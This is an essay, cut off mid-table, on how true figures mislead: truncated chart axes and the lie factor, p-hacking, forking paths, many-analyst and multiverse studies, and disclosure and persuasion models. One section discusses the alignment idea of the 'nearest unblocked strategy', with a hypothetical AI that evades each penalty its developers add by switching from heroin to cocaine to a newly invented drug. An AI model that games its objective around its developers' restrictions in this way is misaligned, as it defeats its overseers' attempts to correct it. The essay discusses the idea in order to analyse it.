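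Edward Tufte proposed measuring this kind of exaggeration with the *lie factor*, the size of the effect in the graphic divided by the size of the effect in the data. If the axis starts at 80, bars for 82 and 86 are 2 and 6 units tall. The bars differ by 200% and the data by 4.88%, so the lie factor is 200 / 4.88, or about 41. For two bars, the formula simplifies to a / (a − t), where a is the smaller value and t is the start of the axis. The larger value cancels out, so the lie factor depends only on the share of the shorter bar that the presenter cuts off.

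| Axis starts at | Bar lengths | Second bar looks | Lie factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82 and 86 | 5% taller | 1 |
| 50 | 32 and 36 | 13% taller | 2.6 |
| 70 | 12 and 16 | 33% taller | 6.8 |
| 80 | 2 and 6 | 200% taller | 41 |

*Truncating the Y-Axis*, by Correll, Bertini and Franconeri, reproduces a Fox News chart of a US tax rate that would rise from 35% to 39.6% if the Bush tax cuts expired. The axis started at 34%, which made the second bar nearly six times as tall as the first and gave the chart a lie factor of 35. The Conservative Party's graphic of new homes, which made a 6% difference look like a doubling, had a lie factor of about 16.

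### What truncation does to readers

Truncating an axis makes differences seem bigger to most people, though not necessarily by as much as the lie factor, which describes only the drawing. A reader who sees a bar three times as tall may not think the value is three times as large. In five studies, Yang, Restrepo and Stanley (2019), in *Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers*, found the effect in 83.5% of participants. It persisted after they taught people about truncated axes, and skill at reading graphs did not predict how strongly it affected them. PhD students in both the humanities and quantitative fields were susceptible. The quantitative students resisted slightly better, but only without a warning about truncated axes, so their training may have helped little more than a warning would.

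In an experiment by Correll and colleagues, truncating the axis exaggerated differences about as much in line charts as in bar charts. They asked 40 people to rate, on a five-point scale, how different the values in a chart were or how quickly they were changing. The axis started at 0%, 25% or 50%, and ratings rose with each step, by 0.36 points between 0% and 25%. Many guides to chart design treat truncation as a problem for bar charts but not for line charts, which show values by position instead of length.

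A second experiment, with 32 people, tested two bar chart designs that made the truncation obvious. One had a visible break in the axis and the bars, and the other had bars that faded out at the bottom. Neither design significantly lowered the ratings. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but a presenter can't assume that a break mark cancels the exaggeration.

Truncation seems to have less influence on opinions. In *Misleading graphs in context*, Driessen, Vos and colleagues (2022) showed 247 American adults a line chart of the growing population of the "bluebeak", an invented bird in Denmark. Some read that the bird was endangered and others that it was an invasive species harming the ecosystem. They then rated the situation from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). The endangered group's ratings were 1.86 points higher than the invasive group's, while truncating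 the axis raised ratings by only 0.25. Truncation had a clearer effect on estimates of the increase, which was about 16%. People who saw the truncated chart guessed about 9 percentage points higher than those who saw the full chart.

Driessen and colleagues concluded that people may be less susceptible to misleading graphs than experts thought, partly because both effects of truncation lost statistical significance when they added graph literacy to the analysis. However, the new model let the effects vary with literacy, so the nonsignificant results were for someone who scored zero on the literacy test. At the average score of about 1.7, the effects implied by the model are still about 9 points on the estimates and 0.26 on the ratings. Truncation probably made the increase look larger, but whether readers welcomed the increase depended mostly on the story.

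### When a zero baseline hides the change

Including zero on the axis can mislead too. In 2015 the magazine *National Review* tweeted a chart of the average global temperature since 1880 on an axis that ran from −10 to 110 degrees Fahrenheit, which made more than a century of warming look almost flat. Zero on the Fahrenheit scale is arbitrary, so percentage changes in Fahrenheit temperatures are meaningless. A rise from 57°F to 59°F is an increase of 3.5%, but the same rise in Celsius, from 13.9°C to 15°C, is 8%.

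Chart designers have argued about the zero baseline for decades. Darrell Huff argued in *How to Lie with Statistics* (1954) that charts should start at zero because truncation falsifies "the impression that it gives", even when the data are accurate. Tufte advises a baseline that shows the data when plotting changes over time, even if that leaves out zero. In a 2020 post for the software company Tableau, Correll calls people who object to all truncation "Anathemists" and those who exempt line charts "Line Chart Exceptionists".

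In the experiment on bars and lines, truncation exaggerated differences in both, which weakens the case for treating line charts as an exception. A better defence of a truncated chart is that the difference it enlarges matters, as a small change in a share price does to someone who owns a lot of shares. Correll and colleagues reject a simple division into honest and dishonest charts, because how large a difference ought to look depends on the subject.

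Witt (2019), in *Graph Construction*, proposes centring the axis on the average and making it span about 1.5 standard deviations. The rule is for fields such as psychology, where researchers judge the size of an effect against the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10, the axis would span 15 points. A gap of 8 points, which psychologists conventionally call large, would fill just over half the chart's height, and a small gap of 3 points would fill a fifth. On an axis from 0 to 100, they would fill 8% and 3%.

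Witt tested the idea in five experiments with 9 to 20 students each. The students looked at charts of simulated test scores and said whether the effect was absent, small, medium or big. With an axis from 0 to 100, they judged 86% of effects to be absent or small. When the axis covered only the range of the data, they called 49% of the effects big, although most were not. They were most accurate when the axis covered one to two standard deviations.

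Witt scored answers in these experiments against the psychologists' convention, so the results show that her axis makes charts match the convention, but not that the convention identifies the differences that matter. A fall in a hospital's death rate could be small compared with the variation between hospitals and still save many lives. Witt limits the rule to fields where it makes sense to judge differences by the standard deviation, and leaves open whether to use it for bar charts. On an axis that starts at 50%, the bar for a score of 70% is twice as tall as the bar for 60%, and her experiments didn't test whether people would conclude that one group had done twice as well.

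### Exact answers and impressions of size

Truncation does much less harm when people have to work out an exact answer. In *To Cut or Not To Cut?*, Long and Kay (2024) showed 122 people bar charts of monthly profits in 2020 and 2021. Truncation barely affected how well people could tell which of two months had the bigger profit gap between the years. It stretches every gap by the same proportion, so the bigger gap still looks bigger. People's estimates of a single gap were also nearly as accurate with truncation as without it.

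Truncating an axis can reverse the apparent order of percentage changes. Suppose profit rises from 60 to 80 in March (33%) and from 40 to 50 in April (25%). If the axis starts at 30, March's bars are 30 and 50 units long, while April's are 10 and 20. April's profit then appears to double, while March's appears to rise by only two-thirds. Any starting point above 20 reverses the order of these two months. Reversals like this made people 12.5 percentage points less likely to correctly pick the larger percentage change. Milder truncation did not detectably reduce accuracy on these comparisons.

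These results are compatible with the effect on impressions. Long and Kay asked questions that people could answer correctly by reading the axis, and let them practise first with feedback. Correll and colleagues mostly asked how large a difference seemed. In their third experiment, 25 people typed in the values of the first and last bars before rating the change. They generally read the values accurately, but still rated the change as more severe when the axis was truncated. An analyst who needs the difference between two bars can probably get it from a truncated chart, but someone glancing at the same chart in a news feed is more likely to get an exaggerated impression of it.

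### Dual, logarithmic and inverted axes

A chart with dual axes plots two series against separate scales, one on each side. This lets the presenter shrink or stretch either series, as the data visualisation site FlowingData explains. Suppose a city's police budget rises from $100 million to $110 million while recorded thefts rise from 5,000 to 10,000. If each axis runs from its series' first value to its last, the two lines coincide, although the budget rose by 10% and thefts by 100%. A reader could easily conclude that the two move together, or even that one causes the other.

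Dual axes are fairly common, though people don't seem to use them more when arguing a case. Lisnic, Polychronis and colleagues (2023), in *Misleading Beyond Visual Tricks*, examined 9,958 Twitter posts with charts about Covid-19. Dual axes appeared in 5.6% of the neutral posts and 4.6% of those that argued for or against something. These figures don't show how readers interpreted the charts.

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 10 to 100 is as tall as the step from 100 to 1,000. As with a relative risk, halving serious failures from 400 to 200 per 10,000 site-years looks the same as halving them from 4 to 2. This is useful for comparing growth rates, but readers who assume a linear scale will underestimate large differences. Bars are even more misleading because a logarithmic axis has no zero, so their relative lengths depend on where the presenter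 starts the axis. For values of 10 and 1,000, the second bar is three times as long as the first if the axis starts at 1, but twice as long if it starts at 0.1.

Nature (2024) describes a survey in which 88% of scientific papers contained a bar chart, and 29% of those papers had at least one that distorted the data. Axes that did not start at zero and mistakes with logarithmic scales were among the most common faults. The researchers did not suggest that anyone had meant to deceive.

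An inverted axis puts larger values lower down, so a rising line means a fall. Readers who see the line before the labels may get the direction wrong, but some evidence suggests that they can adjust. *Do Language Model Agents Align with Humans in Rating Visualizations?* (2025) describes an experiment in which people rated the size of values on scatter plots. Values seemed larger when the researchers changed the axis limits so that the same points sat nearer the top. With an inverted axis the pattern reversed, so participants were apparently following the axis's direction and not just the height of the points. However, someone skimming a trend might pay less attention to the scale than someone rating values. Lisnic and colleagues cite another experiment in which inverted axes did distort people's perception of the data.

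### Selected data, time windows and captions

Most of the misleading posts that Lisnic and colleagues found used charts with no design faults. Only 12% of all the posts broke a common design rule, and the share was about the same for posts with faulty reasoning (11%) and posts without it (13%). According to a summary by the researchers' Visualization Design Lab (2023), 84% of the posts that interpreted a chart were misleading, but fewer than 1% of the people who wrote those misleading posts had misread the chart.

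One post compared US Covid-19 cases from early July to mid-August in 2020 and 2021. Cases were higher in August 2021, and the author suggested that vaccination had failed. The chosen window left out the sharp fall in cases during the vaccine rollout earlier that year. Another post used a chart of Swedish deaths approaching zero to argue that restrictions were unnecessary everywhere. It left out Sweden's neighbours, which had stricter rules and fewer deaths. In a third, someone had annotated the Mexican government's chart of cases to credit a fall to ivermectin, which clinical trials had not shown to work against the disease. Checking the plotted values in these charts would not keep a reader from reaching the wrong conclusion.

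Lisnic and colleagues counted a post as misleading if its text drew a conclusion from the chart through faulty reasoning. They adopted this definition after four people tried to judge directly how deceptive the charts were and disagreed widely. The definition covers the post's argument rather than what readers believed, so a chart with a truncated axis and a neutral caption would not count even if it misled thousands of people. The study therefore shows that people can argue badly from well-designed charts, but not that bad design is harmless. Design faults were much more common, at about 57%, in an earlier collection of charts that people had publicly labelled as misleading, perhaps because a truncated axis is easier to spot than a missing country.

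Showing more of the data can help readers judge a selected example. *Guardrail Selection in Line Charts to Contextualize Persuasive Visualizations* (Nadib, Kogan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with charts of a single country's Covid-19 infections or a single company's share price. Captions praised the country's response as "one of the most effective" or the shares as "one of the best investments", although both had done slightly worse than average. The 487 participants estimated where the country or company ranked on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding comparison lines reduced the average error by 5.3 points for countries and 3.25 for shares. A longer time window might help too, but the experiment did not vary the dates shown.

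Comparison lines showing the spread of the whole dataset improved accuracy, but lines for similar countries or companies did not do so reliably. For Covid-19, lines for similar countries led to worse estimates than no comparison, since a country can look good beside its neighbours and still do badly by world standards. Yet comparison lines raised trust in the chart by about half a point on a seven-point scale, even when the researchers picked them at random. A presenter could therefore make a misleading chart more believable by adding a few flattering comparisons.

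### Correcting readers after they are misled

Corrections can only partly reduce the effect of a truncated chart. In *Debunking strategies for misleading bar charts*, Wijnker, Smeets and colleagues asked 441 Americans to rate the difference between two bars from 0 (very small) to 100 (very big). Participants then saw one of four corrections to the truncated charts: an accurate redrawing, a visual cue pointing out the axis, a written explanation of it, or a written warning about possible deception.

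Ratings fell by an average of 12 points when people saw the corrections. The accurate redrawing worked best, as expected, since the people who saw it were rating a chart with a full axis. A week later, 400 of the participants rated the original truncated charts again. Their ratings were still 6 points below their initial level, and the four corrections were by then about equally effective.

The lesson carried over only slightly to new charts. Wijnker and colleagues measured how much higher people rated a truncated chart than others rated an accurate version of it. This gap was 32 points before the corrections, and 28 points for new charts both immediately afterwards and a week later. People also gave lower ratings to accurate charts after the corrections, so general caution may explain some of the change. Every group received a correction, so it is hard to rule out that people simply gave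 lower ratings as they saw more charts.

Readers can also notice a truncated axis without recognising it as a problem. In a study of young adults in vocational education, *Debunking misleading graphs effectively* found that many more participants spotted the truncated axis after a correction. Some seemed triumphant at having seen through the trick, while others accepted the axis as part of the chart. No participants mentioned 3D effects as misleading.

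## Many defensible analyses, one reported result

Readers can check a chart's axis from its labels, but they can rarely tell from a published estimate what other results the analyst could have reported from the same data. *Analytic flexibility* is the freedom to choose among several defensible analyses. Suppose an analyst has ten years of records from industrial sites and wants to know whether an inspection programme prevents failures.

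| Decision | Three defensible options |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Serious failures, all failures, or days lost to failures |
| Exclusions | None, sites in their first year, or sites that changed owner |
| Comparison | Sites that never joined, the same sites before they joined, or both |
| Control variables | None, age and size of site, or age, size and industry |
| Model | Simple difference in rates, or either of two kinds of regression |
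| Stopping point | After five years, eight years or all ten |

A *specification* is one complete set of choices. Six decisions with three options each give 3⁶ = 729 specifications, and a seventh would bring the total to 2,187.

Researchers often have more than three options for a single decision about their data. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, looked at how roughly 30 psychology articles treated unusually fast or slow reaction times. They list six definitions of "too fast", such as under 100 or under 300 milliseconds, and twelve of "too slow", from over 1,000 milliseconds to over 5,000. Those rules alone allow 72 combinations, none of which is clearly wrong.

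### Choosing after seeing the results

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its *p-value* is below 5%. The p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect. When there is no real effect, a single planned test therefore gives a false positive 5% of the time, and the chance of at least one false positive in n independent tests is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is 23% for 5 tests, 40% for 10 and 64% for 20. Running many analyses and reporting the one that reached significance is called *p-hacking*.

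Analyses of the same data overlap, so the risk grows more slowly than this formula implies. Simmons and colleagues measured the risk by simulating 15,000 experiments in which the treatment had no effect, mostly with 20 people in each group.

| What the analyst was free to do | False positives at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| Use either of two related outcomes, or their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 people per group if the first test was not significant | 7.7% |
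| Control for gender, or let the effect differ by gender | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and drop one, or keep all three | 12.6% |
| The first two combined | 14.4% |
| The first three combined | 30.9% |
| All four combined | 60.7% |

Three independent tests would give a false positive 14.3% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the three overlapping tests in the first row. Lowering the significance threshold to 1% helps, but an analyst with all four freedoms would still get a false positive 21.5% of the time.

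When researchers stop collecting data matters more than many of them assume. In simulations with no real effect, an analyst who starts with 10 people per group and tests again after adding each pair, up to 50 per group, finds a significant result 22% of the time. Simmons and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted using interim results to decide when to stop. The simulations show how much flexibility can raise the false-positive rate, but not how often researchers use all of it.

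"False-Positive Psychology" reports a real experiment that shows how persuasive a selectively reported result can look. Twenty students listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental track. After adjustment for their fathers' ages, the students who heard the Beatles were almost a year and a half younger than the others, with a p-value of 0.04. That account is true, but it omits that the study had 34 students and a third song, that the students answered ten other questions, and that the researchers checked the results after about every ten participants. Without the adjustment for fathers' ages, the gap shrank to 0.9 years and the p-value rose to 0.33.

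### Forking paths

An analyst can have the same problem after running only one analysis. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) distinguishes four procedures, using y for the data, T for the test and φ for the set of analysis choices.

- T(y): only one test is possible.
- T(y; φ): the analyst makes the choices before seeing the data.
- T(y; φ(y)): the analyst runs one test, but would have chosen a different one if the data had looked different.
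- T(y; φ_best(y)): the analyst runs many tests and reports the best.

Gelman and Loken think p-hacking of the last kind is less common than running a single test whose choice depends on the data, which they call *forking paths*. In their example, a researcher expects Democrats to do better on maths problems about health care and Republicans to do better on problems about the military. The researcher could explain a pattern found only among men by saying that men are more ideological, or one found only among women by saying that women are more sensitive to context. Either analysis would seem a natural test of the theory.

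A researcher can truthfully report running only one test and still have nearly double the usual risk of a false positive, if they chose the test after seeing the data. Suppose there is no real effect and the study has equal numbers of men and women. The researcher sees which sex shows the larger difference and tests only that one, at the 5% level. The test will be significant whenever either sex would have given a significant result, so the false positive rate is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, instead of 5%.

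Gelman and Loken argue that it is fair to criticise researchers for analyses they never ran, because a p-value is by definition a statement about what would happen with other data, so it depends on how the researcher would have analysed those data. They apply this to Daryl Bem's 2011 experiments on extrasensory perception, in which students appeared to predict the position of erotic pictures but not of other pictures. Bem and his co-authors answered that he had predicted the effect for erotic pictures in advance. Gelman and Loken accept that, but argue that significantly worse performance on those pictures could also have supported the theory, since arousal might have interfered with the students' powers.

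*The problems with p-values are not just with p-values* (Gelman, 2016) concludes that even listing every analysis a team ran is not enough to make the team's p-values valid. Readers also can't easily correct for forking paths with a stricter threshold, because nobody knows how many paths to count. *An evaluation of four solutions to the forking paths problem* (Rubin, 2017) also considers preregistration (recording the planned analysis before the results are known), sensitivity analyses and abandoning the standard approach to hypothesis testing. The problem is less serious when effects and samples are large and measurements are precise, since a real effect will then show up in most reasonable analyses.

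### Many teams, one dataset

In a *many-analysts study*, independent teams answer the same question with the same data. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned than to light-skinned players. The data covered 2,053 players and 3,147 referees. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine did not. The teams used 21 combinations of control variables, and their odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31.

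Both summaries make the teams look further apart than most of them were. Twenty-two of the 29 odds ratios were between 1.10 and 1.48, and the two largest were very imprecise. The count of significant results also separates teams with similar estimates, such as one whose estimate of 1.25 was significant and another whose 1.21 was not. No team found a significant effect in the opposite direction.

Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams brain scans from 108 people who had made decisions about gambles. The teams answered nine yes-or-no questions about whether particular brain regions were active. According to *The Failure of Blobology*, the share answering yes ranged from about 6% to 84%. On five of the questions it was between 22% and 37%, so two teams picked at random would have disagreed about 35% to 47% of the time. The article notes that some of the disagreement came from forcing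 teams to answer yes or no. Agreement was higher in *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, a study of optical brain imaging in which at least 80% of 38 teams agreed on five of seven hypotheses about one dataset.

The widest disagreement was over whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams the same survey data from 31 countries to test this hypothesis. Of these teams, 71 produced estimates, from a total of 1,253 models. A quarter of the estimates were significantly negative, 17% were significantly positive and the rest were not significant. The teams reached 89 conclusions, because some drew separate ones for two measures of immigration. Of these conclusions, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported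 it and 12 were that the data could not test it.

Organisers of such studies may pick questions on which they expect disagreement. To get a more typical picture, Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, drew a stratified random sample of 100 published studies. At least five analysts independently tested one claim from each study, producing 504 reanalyses. Analysts reached the original conclusion in 74% of these, found no effect or an inconclusive one in 24%, and found the opposite effect in 2%.

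The analysts agreed less about the size of the effects. Only 34% of the new estimates were within 0.05 standard deviations of the original, and 57% were within 0.20. The new estimates also tended to be smaller, with a median of 0.35 compared with 0.43 in the original studies. Original authors may have favoured analyses that gave large effects, but the analysts may also have leaned towards smaller ones.

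All the analysts supported the original claim in 34 of the 100 studies, and more than half did in 80. If every analyst had the same 74% chance of supporting the original claim, all five would have done so in only about 22 studies. Some claims are therefore much more robust than others, and a reader can't easily tell which from one published analysis. The sample may make research look more robust than it is, because Aczel and colleagues left out studies whose data they couldn't get or whose original results they couldn't reproduce.

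### The analysts' own views

Breznau and colleagues found no significant link between the teams' results and their attitudes to immigration. But Borjas and Breznau (2026), in a reanalysis titled *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reported that teams in favour of immigration tended to find that it raised support for social policies, while teams against it tended to find that it lowered support. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, count 42 teams with a stated position and put the average gap between the two sides' estimates at 0.028.

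Borjas and Breznau argue that the first paper missed the link because it controlled for the teams' choices of model. If researchers' views affect their results by influencing those choices, controlling for the choices hides that effect, just as comparing only patients with the same blood pressure would hide the benefit of a drug that works by lowering it. They found that combinations of five choices, such as which countries to include and how to measure immigration, accounted for about two-thirds of the gap between the two sides.

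The evidence is weak, however. Only 9 of the 71 teams counted as anti-immigration. Their average estimate was −0.019, compared with 0.014 for pro-immigration teams, and the gap became large and significant only after adjusting for other characteristics, mainly academic discipline. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) say that a coding error effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams whose results contradicted the finding. They report that correcting the error makes the effect insignificant, as does using the first paper's outcome measure and weights. Borjas and Breznau reject these criticisms in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*.

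The finding should therefore be treated as unproven. Both sides used the same 71 teams' results, so their dispute is itself an example of analytic flexibility.

### Different questions and unequal skill

Disagreement between teams is less worrying if some of them were less competent. Kummerfeld and Jones (2023), in *One data set, many analysts*, argue that three avoidable pitfalls contributed to the spread in these studies. The red-card data could mislead analysts in at least one way, because they gave each player's club and league only at the time of collection, while the red cards came from the player's whole career. Ten teams controlled for club or league, and the leader of one suspected that this was why some results were not significant. The organisers asked all ten to rerun their models without those variables and let them choose which version to submit.

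General measures of skill explain very little of the variation in results, though. In the red-card study, neither the analysts' expertise nor other analysts' ratings of their methods accounted for the differences. Breznau and colleagues found no link with expertise either. Aczel and colleagues found that analysts who rated themselves as more expert were no more likely to match the original result, but most rated themselves highly, so this is weak evidence about beginners. Analyses that reviewers rated as medium quality agreed with the original conclusions slightly more often than those rated as high quality.

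The teams may also have been answering different questions. "Are referees more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players?" could refer to all players, or to players who are alike in position, age and other respects. The choice of controls seemed to matter. All the teams controlled for how many games each player had played. The three that controlled for nothing else got odds ratios from 1.38 to 1.71, all significant. The six that used at least six other controls got 1.12 to 1.34, with only two significant. But the remaining 20 teams used one to four others, and their estimates covered the full range from 0.89 to 2.93. The number of controls therefore can't explain the extremes, although which ones the teams chose might.

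Experiments usually leave less room for interpretation than observational data. In the sample of 100 studies, all the analysts agreed with the original claim for nearly half of the experiments but fewer than a third of the observational studies. Defining the question more tightly probably reduces disagreement but doesn't eliminate it. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) specified in advance the exact quantity to estimate, and their AI analysts still disagreed about whether one effect was positive or negative.

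Breznau and colleagues tried to trace the immigration results to 107 choices the teams made. These explained only 2.6% of the variation, and the researchers' characteristics explained at most another 1.2%. The remainder isn't random, since running the same code on the same data gives the same answer. Borjas and Breznau cite later work showing that combinations of choices explain much more than individual choices do. The teams also interpreted their results differently. The share of a team's own estimates that supported its conclusion explained only about a third of the variation in conclusions.

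Even if each team had correctly answered a slightly different question, a presenter could still look at the answers and choose the question with the answer that suited them best. A reader told only that "referees are biased" would not know which question the presenter had chosen.

### Multiverse analysis

In a *multiverse analysis*, one analyst runs every reasonable combination of choices instead of recruiting many teams. A *specification curve* plots the resulting estimates from lowest to highest, with a grid underneath showing the choices behind each one.

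Suppose the analyst of the inspection programme runs all 729 specifications. The 243 that measure days lost to failures show no benefit, and the other 486 show reductions of 10% to 50%. A presenter who reports only the 50% quotes a correct result, but a reader who saw all 729 results would expect a smaller benefit and know that it depends on which outcome is measured.

Miao and colleagues propose the *m-value*, the chance that another plausible analysis would have produced a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. They used AI agents to generate a range of plausible analyses of immigration, and 13.5% of the human analyses fell in the most extreme 5% of that range. Selective reporting could explain the excess, but the human teams may instead have tried reasonable methods that the agents did not.

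The specifications in a specification curve share data and often share assumptions, so they can all be wrong together. Even if 90% of them are significant, that alone doesn't show that the effect is probably real. Borjas and Breznau found an effect of ideology that was significant at the looser 10% level in 88% of 883 specifications. If the coding error that Auspurg and Brüderl describe affected most of those models, the high percentage would offer little reassurance. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* states that multiverse analysis assumes all the analyses in it are correct.

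Someone still has to decide which specifications are reasonable, and that choice can change the result. In the inspection example, a presenter who dropped days lost as an outcome would have 486 specifications left, all showing a benefit. A critic could instead add two outcomes that inspections were unlikely to affect. If neither outcome showed a benefit, the share of specifications showing one would fall from two-thirds to two-fifths. Both could publish a complete curve for the options they had chosen.

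Researchers disagree about how strictly to limit which models are included. In *Reply to Auspurg*, Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025) respond to the argument that results become more reliable when analysts include only "justified" models. They answer that experts often disagree about what is justified, and that the widely used model Auspurg recommends can increase bias. But including every model is no more neutral, because some control variables bias the estimate.

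In many-analysts studies, people outside the original team choose the methods, and they may think of options the team would have missed. These studies take far more organisation, though, and five analysts may not cover the full range of defensible methods. An easier safeguard is to have people who disagree about the answer settle the list of options before anyone sees the results.

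## What a presenter limited to true figures can still achieve

A presenter who can't use false figures can still choose which true ones to show. In this hypothetical example with made-up results, a company that sells the inspection programme wants as many site owners as possible to sign up, and has tried four descriptions on different groups of owners.

| Description | True? | Owners who sign up |
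|---|---|---|
| "Prevents 90% of serious failures" | No | 70% |
| "Halves serious failures" | Yes | 55% |
| Failures and shutdowns, with and without the programme | Yes | 30% |
| "Prevents 2 serious failures per 10,000 site-years" | Yes | 20% |

If a regulator bans false figures, the company switches from the first description to the second, and sign-ups fall from 70% to 55%. That is an improvement, but only 30% of owners sign up when they see the full results, so the ban removes 15 of the 40 percentage points that the first description added.

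A presenter limited to true reports picks the one that gets the largest share of readers to do what the presenter wants. Adding another true report to the options can raise that share but can't lower it, so a company with 729 defensible analyses can persuade at least as large a share of readers as a company with one, and usually a larger one. A ban on false figures works best where the facts leave little to choose from, for example if failures did not fall on any measure or at any kind of site.

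### The nearest unblocked strategy

The same problem comes up in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher in the field, called it the *nearest unblocked strategy*. According to the entry of that name on Arbital, a reference site about alignment, penalising the option that best serves a system's goal may just lead the system to the most similar option that escapes the penalty. In the entry's example, developers give an AI the goal of making people happy, and it plans to give them heroin. When they penalise that, it plans to give them cocaine instead. After they penalise every known drug, it plans to invent a new one.

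This is likely only when the system is searching for whatever achieves its goal and there are too many options for anyone to list all the bad ones. In noughts and crosses, a ban on playing in the centre would work, because anyone can check that no other square does the same job. Statistical reporting is much more open-ended, since a presenter who can't use one denominator or time window can usually find another. Arbital notes that people behave similarly when a law bans a profitable practice, often moving to something that barely complies.

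In a reply to the entry, the AI researcher Paul Christiano doubts that sensible developers would build a system that maximises one goal subject to a list of exceptions, because the design is obviously hopeless. He may be right about AI developers, but a regulator of statistical claims doesn't choose the presenters' goals. A sales department that tries to win as many customers as possible without making any claim on a banned list already works this way.

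### The best of several honest estimates

A simple model shows how much a presenter can gain by selection alone. Suppose the inspection programme has no effect, and the company reports the highest of k equally valid estimates of its effect. Each estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many repetitions. The estimates follow a bell curve around zero, and their typical error, the *standard error*, is σ.

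If the estimates are independent, the expected value of the highest is

E[max] = σ × k ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(k−1) dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x, and Φ(x)^(k−1) is the chance that the other k − 1 estimates all fall below x. The largest estimate averages 1.54σ for k = 10 and 2.51σ for k = 100. If the standard error is 10 percentage points, a presenter who picks the best of ten estimates can, on average, make a useless programme appear to cut failures by about 15 points, or by about 25 points if there are a hundred to choose from. A reader who saw all ten and averaged them would have an estimate with a standard error of about 3 points, and would probably conclude that the programme did little or nothing.

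Estimates from the same data usually share much of their error, which leaves less to choose between. If every pair has correlation ρ, each estimate can be written as

σ(√ρ × C + √(1 − ρ) × Eᵢ)

where C is an error common to all the estimates and Eᵢ is an independent error specific to estimate i. The company can't gain anything from C, because it is the same whichever estimate they report. The expected gain therefore shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ).

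| Number of estimates | Independent | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 0.40σ | 0.18σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 1.09σ | 0.49σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 1.77σ | 0.79σ |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ | 2.29σ | 1.03σ |

Picking the highest of a hundred estimates with a correlation of 0.9 lets the company inflate its result less, on average, than picking the highest of three independent ones (0.85σ). The independent column fits a presenter choosing among separate trials or regions better than an analyst trying different control variables on one dataset.

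Collecting more data also helps, since four times as much data halves σ and so halves the gain. But it only helps with chance errors. If the programme really does reduce minor failures and not serious ones, a presenter can still choose which of those outcomes to report, however large the study is.

A reader who knew k and ρ could subtract the expected gain from selection. Without them, a reported effect of two standard errors is ambiguous. It is the average result of a single estimate when the true effect is that large, and also the average result of picking the largest of about 30 independent estimates when there is no effect. Selection also raises the chance of a false positive, as did the multiple tests in the previous section.

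### When silence counts as bad news

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom gave reasons in 1981 to think that selective reporting would fail. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) considers a salesman who can conceal any of several pieces of data about a product but can't misreport them. If disclosure costs nothing and the buyer can detect that something is missing, the buyer should assume that anything left out is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything.

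Suppose an auditor rates inspection companies from 1 to 5, with each rating equally common. A company can publish its rating or keep quiet, and owners pay more for a company they expect to have a higher rating.

1. If every company kept quiet, owners would expect a rating of 3. Companies rated 4 or 5 would do better by publishing.
2. A silent company would then have a rating of 1, 2 or 3, so owners would expect a 2. Companies rated 3 would now publish.
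3. Silence would then mean a 1 or a 2, which averages 1.5, so companies rated 2 would publish as well.
4. Only companies rated 1 would have no reason to publish, and owners would correctly assume that a silent company was one of them.

The argument depends on owners knowing that every company has a rating. Suppose instead that half of the companies have never had an audit and are, on average, as good as the rest. Of every ten companies, five have no rating and the other five are rated 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Those rated 3 or more publish their ratings, while those rated 1 or 2 stay silent, as do the five without ratings. Owners who reason perfectly will expect a silent company to be worth (5 × 3 + 1 + 2) / 7, or about 2.6, so they will think a company rated 1 is much better than it is.

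Readers of statistics usually don't know what a presenter has left out. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, imagines a furnace salesman whose chart shows that one model has a lower lifetime cost, including purchase and fuel. A buyer who knows the trade might ask about repairs, or about a rival model missing from the chart, but most buyers don't know what else the salesman could have shown them. Similarly, someone reading a single estimate can't tell whether the analyst ran one analysis or a hundred. A reader who assumes the worst and subtracts 2.5 standard errors from every result will dismiss many real effects reported by people who ran only one analysis.

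The reader also has to know what the presenter wants, because if an analyst might be for or against the inspection programme, a missing figure could be bad news or good news. Disclosure must also take little effort for both the presenter and the reader, and a full account of 729 analyses takes a lot. In another version of Milgrom's model, the salesman reports the most favourable data and withholds the rest. A fully rational buyer would still not be fooled on average, because they would assume the data they saw were the best the salesman had.

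### Choosing what to find out

A presenter who discloses everything to a perfectly rational reader can still have some influence if they can choose which data to collect. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2009) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and must report the full outcome of any investigation. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and wants to reach the right verdict in each case. The judge would acquit everyone if there were no investigations, and would convict 30% of defendants if every investigation were perfect.

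The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and does so three times in seven when the defendant is innocent.

| Per 100 defendants | Guilty | Innocent | Total |
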